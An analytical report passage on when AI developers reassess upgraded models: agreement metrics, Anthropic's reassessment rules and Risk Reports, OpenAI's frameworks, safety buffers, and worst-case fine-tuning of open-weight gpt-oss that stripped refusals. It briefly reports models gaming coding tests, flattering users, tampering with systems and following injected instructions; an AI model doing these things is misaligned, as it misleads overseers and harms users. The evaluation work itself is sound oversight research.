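If an upgrade takes a model from levels 3, 3, 4 and 2 to levels 4, 3, 4 and 1, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. If a second upgrade raises the first domain from 4 to 5, it adds a distance of 1, making the distance from the original 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure because steps in the same direction add up. It could therefore help with the problem of small increases described in the previous section, if the assessor keeps comparing new versions with the first one. They also consider using only the largest single change, which might suit a risk assessment better because a big gain in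 one dangerous area matters more than four small gains elsewhere.

However, a capability profile leaves out what a model tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, could change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave this to future work. Until someone adds one, the method could miss the kind of change that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

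Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that average scores hide. For this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It applies to multiple-choice tests and compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

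To get the observed agreement on one question, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages the totals over all questions. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, then

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that they make the same mistake. CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected from two independent models, and −1 for perfect disagreement.

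As an invented example, a model and its upgrade answer ten questions with four options each. Both get 8 out of 10.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | C | A | D |
| Original | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | C | B | A |
| Upgrade | B | A | B | D | A | B | D | C | A | D |

If each model puts all its probability on the answer it chose, the two agree on questions 3 to 8, so the observed agreement is 0.6. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.6 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about −0.15, which means the two models agree slightly less than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If questions 1 and 2 were about when to call an ambulance and questions 9 and 10 were about the names of bones, the change would be serious, but the equal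 scores would not show it.

CAPA also depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If both models had failed on questions 9 and 10, CAPA would be 1 with the same wrong answers and about 0.42 with different ones.

CAPA measures whether a model has changed, but not whether the change is good or bad. Suppose the original had answered 6 of 10 questions correctly, and the upgrade had answered those 6 and 2 more correctly, with the same wrong answers to the last 2. CAPA would be only about 0.59, even though the change is a pure improvement. Someone would still have to read the questions whose answers changed.

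CAPA can also be 0 when an uncertain model is compared with an exact copy of itself. If a model gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with the copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. An assessor would need to compare the original model with itself first and use that score as the baseline for "no change".

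Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the result depends strongly on the assessor's choice of questions. They prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because these reflect broad changes. In a risk assessment, the dependence on questions can help, because the assessor can concentrate on dangerous subjects. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether an agent asks permission or reports its work honestly. Goel and colleagues suggested a version for other kinds of question but didn't test it. Assessors would still need tests in which the model acts, like those OpenAI and AISI ran.

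Direct comparison takes a lot of testing, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also look for proxies. These include the cost of the modification, the computation it used, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. To test a proxy, researchers would apply one method, such as a common kind of fine-tuning, to several models in varying amounts, then check whether the proxy predicted the change in the models' capability profiles. Each method would need its own experiments, because some methods achieve much more than others with the same computation.

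The medical experiment suggests a limit to such proxies. The copies of the small Qwen model trained on wrong advice and those trained on correct advice went through the same fine-tuning procedure, so a rule based on cost or computation would have treated them alike. Proxies may still work as a first screen for large changes, but they are unlikely to replace looking at the training data and testing the fine-tuned model.

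Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of these measures. They regard that as a policy and legal choice, and note that regulators would need data on how many models each threshold would cover. They also consider whether a developer could, before release, calculate and allow for the largest change in behaviour that a given amount of fine-tuning could cause. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon, because in general nobody can predict how a model will adapt to new data without seeing the data.

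## When developers test an improved model again

Nobody can calculate in advance how much an upgrade will change a model, so developers have to test the upgraded version. Thorough testing is expensive, partly because it can include trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A company that releases an upgrade every ten weeks may not want to repeat those trials each time, so it needs a rule for deciding which upgrades get a full assessment and which get only a few quick tests.

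### Anthropic's fourfold and six-month rules

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic's rule contained two numbers. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to run preliminary tests on its models. A comprehensive assessment would follow if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) would improve them.
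- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order an assessment. In the earlier example of a model family whose scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, a fourfold increase would raise scores by 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 points.

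Better prompts and scaffolds counted as elicitation methods, and the rule covered existing models as well as new ones. A model could therefore become due for reassessment after six months even if nobody had changed its weights.

Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely. It defined effective compute by the performance of pre-trained models and planned to track it during pre-training, so that measure suited a new base model better than a fine-tuned upgrade or a new scaffold. Calendar time is easy to verify, though six months of work can produce a large gain or almost none.

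The interval was originally three months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These omissions support the case for a longer interval, because a rushed test can miss more than a late one. But at the 2026 pace, developers can upgrade a model twice in the six months between full assessments.

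In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic also had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because that training could hide its abilities, and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have. They also had to make an informal forecast of how far additional training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing.

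The policy addressed the dispute over whether an improvement is a new risk by including ordinary improvements over the following months in the original assessment and leaving out only surprising ones. This approach depends on forecasts, and Anthropic conceded that the effects of improvements were very difficult to estimate.

### The release of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to the three-month-old Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither condition, so the policy didn't require new tests of dangerous capabilities. The company ran some anyway, but only automated ones. The table shows some of their results, along with results from two tests of behaviour.

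| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| A long virology task (score from 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Speeding up AI training code | 2.99 times | 2.84 times |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Coding tasks on which the model gamed the tests | 9% | 12% |

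The changes are small and go in both directions, which fits Anthropic's description of an incremental improvement. The hacking figures are a generous measure of ability, because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

"No further testing" was less risky than it sounds because Anthropic had already put Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and it kept them for Opus 4.1. The tests therefore only had to show that the new model was still well below the next level. Exactly when a model crosses a threshold matters less if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

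Still, this provides less evidence than a full assessment would. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model. It also skipped a second set of AI research tests, a survey of its own staff's use of the model and new testing by government partners. The addendum doesn't give the estimated gain in effective compute, so outsiders can't check the company's claim that it was less than fourfold.

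One result was also fairly close to Anthropic's threshold, which was 50% of the hard software problems, or 21 out of 42. Opus 4.1 solved 1.8 more problems than Opus 4, and two more gains of that size would bring the total to 22.

Neither condition in the rule concerned how a model behaves, so the rule would not have required the kind of tests that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic still ran a lighter check of Opus 4.1's behaviour. It found that the model cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, but might be slightly more likely to game its tasks in ordinary use.

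### How small upgrades add up

Whether a series of small upgrades triggers a full assessment depends on which model the developer compares each new version with. Suppose each upgrade improves a model as much as multiplying its effective compute by 1.3 would.

| Upgrade | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.20 |
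| 4 | 1.3 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.71 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.83 |

If the developer compares each upgrade with the last fully assessed model, the sixth passes the fourfold mark. No upgrade triggers an assessment if each is compared only with the previous release, because the gain is always 1.3. After twelve such upgrades, the model would be as good as one with about 23 times the effective compute, and the developer would not have had to assess it fully.

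Anthropic's version 2.2 used the last fully assessed model as the baseline, which is the safer choice and also makes improvements easier to detect. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points to the score, a 1.3-fold increase adds about 1 point, far too little to notice on a test with 100 tasks. Six such upgrades together add about 7 points.

The six-month rule would usually take effect before the fourfold rule. If the upgrades come ten weeks apart, six months have passed by the third one, when the gain is still only 2.2 times. At that pace, the six-month rule is the main protection against small gains adding up, and the fourfold rule matters mostly for sudden jumps.

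After a full assessment, the newly assessed model becomes the baseline, and later improvements are counted from there. This is less dangerous than the moving baselines that critics of marginal risk object to, where developers use the comparison to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's rule, the company used the comparison only to decide when to test, then judged the results against a fixed capability threshold. The protection fails if a developer counts a quick check as a full assessment, because each small upgrade would then become the baseline for the next.

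### Risk Reports since February 2026

Anthropic had begun to doubt its thresholds before it replaced the rule. On 10 February 2026, the company said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because this baseline is fixed, a model that clearly exceeds it after several small upgrades still requires a report.

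Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together rather than one at a time. Minor revisions between April and July led to version 3.4, under which Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a date at most 30 days before publication, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than earlier ones.

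Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of discovering that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research.

The new rules are stricter in some ways, since they explicitly cover internal models and every public model eventually enters a Risk Report, however small the improvement. A model released just after one report's cut-off date might not be covered for about seven months, because that report can take up to 30 days to appear and the next comes six months later. But Anthropic also publishes a system card with each model release, so some public evidence normally appears much sooner.

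The weakness is that "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold and the baseline includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card. If every card contains such an analysis, each upgrade becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the example above, none of the six upgrades would have to count as significantly more capable. The company would have published something about each of them, and the regular Risk Reports would cover the accumulated change, but the trigger between reports might never apply. Version 2.2 avoided this problem because only a comprehensive assessment moved the baseline.

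Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that a periodic review can change a risk rating for reasons that a rule based only on higher test scores would miss. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the report covers two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, the more capable of which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. The company called that model a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. It also raised one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models.

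### Comparison with the most capable model

Anthropic's recent system cards compare an upgraded model with both its predecessor and the company's most capable model. The reasoning is that if a stronger model has been fully assessed and its risks are acceptable, a weaker one should add little risk. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 but no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low under its current safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

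This comparison saves a lot of work. For models that don't advance the frontier, the company may omit trials with human participants, which it considers unlikely to change the result. The comparison also avoids the problem of accumulating upgrades, as long as the strongest model stays the same. If a company keeps improving its strongest model, however, the limit for its other models rises too.

A model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous subject. Suppose the strongest model scores 80 on hacking and 40 on biology, while an upgrade to a cheaper model scores 60 and 50. The upgrade's average is lower (55 compared with 60), but it would help more with a biological weapon. Anthropic partly guards against overlooking this by judging each subject separately. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 was clearly behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it found.

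The ranking was less clear in biology. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model based on additional evidence. Anthropic may well be right, but the case shows that automated tests alone can't always establish that a model is weak enough for developers to skip the expensive trials.

The comparison can also miss differences in who has access. Mythos Preview was not on general release, whereas anyone could use Opus 4.8. A less capable model can carry risks that the stronger one didn't if many more people use it. Anthropic added two such risks to its analysis of Opus 4.8: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, and that it might undermine decisions within major governments.

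Safeguards and behaviour can also differ between models. Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that all users could search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to manipulate with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, though Anthropic says its other protections closed the gap in practice. If the original assessment of the strongest model was too optimistic, the company repeats the mistake with every model it clears by comparison.

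### OpenAI's tests and the release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead listed the kinds of release that needed assessment, including new frontier models, changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, and incremental updates that were unexpectedly more capable.

A company can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable without testing it, so OpenAI's framework combined two kinds of tests. The company could run automated evaluations often and cheaply, then check the results with less frequent "deep dives", such as work with outside experts. The framework also treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, so the true figure could be higher by an unknown amount.

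The framework appeared in the same week as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. When the model came to ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and didn't surpass o3, the company's leading reasoning model at the time.

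OpenAI's defence relies on the same kind of argument as Anthropic's comparison with its strongest model, and has the same limits. Soon after GPT-4.1's release, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment described in the previous section, reported that it gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after the same kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI could not have found this difference by comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's, though the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous in ordinary use.

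OpenAI has since become more forthcoming, as its cards and addenda for small GPT-6 updates show.

### How large a safety buffer should be

All these rules leave a gap between full assessments, and the safety buffer has to cover whatever might happen in between. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Since February 2025 it has instead used early-warning evaluations, with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level to catch models that might reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking but didn't reach the dangerous level. Google said that revisions over the next few months might reach it, and sped up its work on safeguards.

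To size a buffer, a developer has to estimate several possible changes and subtract them from the threshold. In the hypothetical case of the 100 hacking tasks, the company requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60. It might allow for the following:

- **Further training:** 6 points, for a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next full assessment.
- **Better elicitation:** 13 points, the difference in the earlier example between a good scaffold and fine-tuning.
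- **Chance:** 8 points, because another 100 tasks of the same kind could give a different score. For a score of 33, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or 4.7 points, and 1.645 times that gives a one-sided 95% margin of about 8.

The buffer is 6 + 13 + 8 = 27 points, so the company should act at 33. This is cautious, since the three are unlikely to all go badly at once.

The score at which the company must act depends mostly on how much better elicitation is forecast to add. If the forecast is 3 points, the company can wait until the model scores 43, but if it is 25, the company has to act at 21. The model in the example scored 40 at release, so it would need the stronger safeguards only under the second forecast. Testing more often makes much less difference. A full assessment after every doubling of effective compute, instead of every fourfold increase, would let the company wait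 only about 3 points longer.

Anthropic's first policy set a buffer of six times effective compute. Testing after every fourfold increase leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else. In the example, a sixfold increase raises the score by about 8 points, far short of the 27 needed, though the shortfall would be smaller on a test where scores rise faster with compute.

The company dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also admitted that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Dropping a number that nobody could justify was reasonable, but outsiders can check whether a company kept a sixfold buffer more easily than whether its buffer was large enough.

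Anthropic still used less formal buffers. Under version 2.2, if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Outside partners also helped set two lines for each task in the biology tests it gave Opus 4.1. A score below the lower line meant the model clearly couldn't do the task, and one above the upper line meant it could. Opus 4.1 stayed below the lower line on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, the room for further improvement was less certain.

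### Scores for the frameworks, and the companies' replies

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared these policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries, and considered how the companies account for post-training enhancements. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

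These overall scores cover far more than post-training enhancements, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their practice. A company can do more or less than its policy requires. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 when its policy didn't require it to, but in 2024 it fell short of a buffer its policy promised. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which removed the two numbers from its rule for reassessment.

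Critics of the rewrite object more to what it allows the company to do after an assessment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays several complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Testing at better times matters less if a bad result doesn't oblige the company to act.

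Anthropic answers in its policy that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace of development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to Mythos and very aggressive filtering of biology requests. These decisions show that the company sometimes holds back, but past voluntary restraint is weaker assurance than a rule that applies to future decisions. thezvi also notes that METR questioned a Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

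### When the pace of improvement changes

A fixed interval between assessments gives less protection if models start to improve faster. Anthropic's policy illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, from three times more computation and methods three times as efficient. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

| Rate of progress | Gain in six months | Time to a fourfold gain |
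|---|---|---|
| Ninefold a year | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 81-fold a year | 9 times | 3.8 months |

At the ordinary rate of progress, a six-month rule triggers an assessment before the gain reaches fourfold, but if that rate doubles, the gain is already ninefold after six months. A developer that schedules assessments by time would therefore have to shorten the interval as progress accelerated.

Anthropic treats such an acceleration as a separate threshold. One way to meet it is to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to the automation of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said that this model had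 not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The first concerns the whole series of models, so no test of a single upgrade could have led to it.

The consequences of the determination are less clear. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, this requirement may not apply yet. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

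On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the pre-training of its next one by at least six weeks. The waiting period doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how much a model has improved, so a misleading test can't prevent it from applying. But it is short, taking up a fifth of a ten-week upgrade cycle, while the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended would take up most or all of one.

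## Models whose weights anyone can download

The rules in the previous section work only if the developer can still act on a later test result. If Anthropic learns that a new scaffold makes one of its models more dangerous, it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, so its assessment before release has to account for whatever other people may later do to the model.

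*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on servers it controls. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI can't recall those copies or see what their owners do with them.

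The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, recommends assessing what a well-resourced outsider could get a model to do by fine-tuning it. In the terms used earlier, this is elicited capability at the budget of the richest likely attacker. That budget matters even if most attackers have little money and skill, because one professional team can modify a model and post the result for everyone else. The framework therefore suggests lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for models that a company hosts and monitors.

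They also want developers to retest a model when its release method changes, for example from access through a company's own servers to a public download, even if the weights stay the same.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version an outsider could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold for it and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

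The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They also made sure the model almost never refused harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

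They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both subjects, so a model that did worse than o3 was presumably below High too.

In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions. They also added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which was the model's weakest skill. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four internal tests.

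| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

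Fine-tuning raised many of the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to the browser. Even with the targeted data, the model remained below human experts at finding errors in procedures.

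The test on failed experiments is the hardest to pass by memorising or looking up answers, because it is based on 52 procedures that can't be found online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down these procedures from their own laboratory work, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. On this test, gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models even before the extra training.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results suggest that gpt-oss came close to o3 in biology and occasionally matched it, rather than always staying below it.

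For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition challenges, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on the final test rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy. No model, including o3, completed any of the five without hints.

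Removing refusals and adding a browser, which had helped in biology, didn't make much difference in hacking. The original model hadn't refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts, and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. Despite extensive training in working as an agent, the model started commands that took too long, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches.

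Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four points. They also extrapolated the model's success rate over repeated attempts (pass@k) and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts.

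### From a fine-tuned score to a decision to release

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The reasoning is that if OpenAI's specialists couldn't push the model past the threshold with a large budget, attackers with less skill and money won't either. Few attackers have better training software than OpenAI. The results are much better evidence than those of the usual test for open-weight models at the time, which measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

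However, failing to reach a threshold doesn't prove that nobody can reach it. Wallace and colleagues concede that their datasets were small and had gaps. The hacking data, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself. The team also didn't try further pre-training, which might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had partly filtered out.

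The conclusion also depends on o3 having been safely below the threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released a few weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology, so o3 may have been only slightly below the threshold there.

Any shortfall in the testing becomes more serious over time. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60 on the 100 hacking tasks, its best fine-tuned version scores 52, and better methods add 3 points a year. If the company hosts the model and reassesses it every six months, the 8-point buffer is ample, because the score rises by only 1.5 points between assessments. If it publishes the weights, the buffer has to be large enough for as long as anyone keeps a copy, but the score reaches 60 in the third year.

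Another limit of the study is that the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. Suppose gpt-oss scores 58 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 54 without it. The release seems to add 4 points to what attackers can already get. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival to 60, the release adds nothing. This strengthens the claim that the marginal risk was small, but it also means that the models already in circulation were more dangerous than the tests suggested, so total risk was higher.

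Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level even if no single release was a clear jump. gpt-oss could be a step in such a series, since they found that it matched or slightly exceeded existing open-weight models in biology, and the next developer can use it as the baseline. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers periodically check whether accumulated progress has changed the right threshold for release.

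A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives outsiders a chance to find stronger elicitation methods while the company can still hold the weights back, but it can't protect against methods that people invent after the weights are published.

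### How the comparison has aged

By November 2026, o3 was far from the frontier, and OpenAI's newest models had passed the High threshold in both subjects. A new open-weight model can therefore be weaker than the best available model and still have reached a dangerous level of ability, which was not the case when the comparison was with o3. Comparing a model with the High threshold is still informative because the threshold describes a level of ability that doesn't depend on what other models can do.

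The 2025 estimate of how far fine-tuning can improve gpt-oss is a poor guide to the most that someone could get from the model today. For supervised training in hacking, Wallace and colleagues used solutions from a forerunner of o3, and anyone repeating the experiment could now use a much stronger teacher model. Training methods have also improved. Cai and colleagues, for example, combined teacher solutions with reinforcement learning in maths. But an attacker has little reason to improve gpt-oss when better open-weight models are free to download.

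AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how quickly those better models arrive. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model it matched in hacking, then counted the months between the two releases. It compared the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including the corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack.

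| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Corporate network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for the best open-weight model, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated the general gap at 4 to 8 months, based on outside data.

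AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The lag therefore applies to the models as their developers released them. Versions fine-tuned for hacking, like the one Wallace and colleagues made from gpt-oss, might be closer to the frontier.

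The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an ability becomes more dangerous as more people can afford it, the lag in months reflects only part of the change in risk.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, equivalent open-weight models would arrive between August and November, but AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight developers would match those jumps.

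The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on joint tests of Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models in offensive hacking. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. The lag between open-weight models and the leading models may have widened again, though a gap in scores doesn't convert directly into months.

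### Filtering the pre-training data

A developer can't control what others do to published weights, but it may be able to make dangerous fine-tuning harder. One way is to remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used an existing language model to list telling terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Running both steps took less than 1% of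 the computation needed to train a model.

The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their knowledge of other subjects showed no decline.

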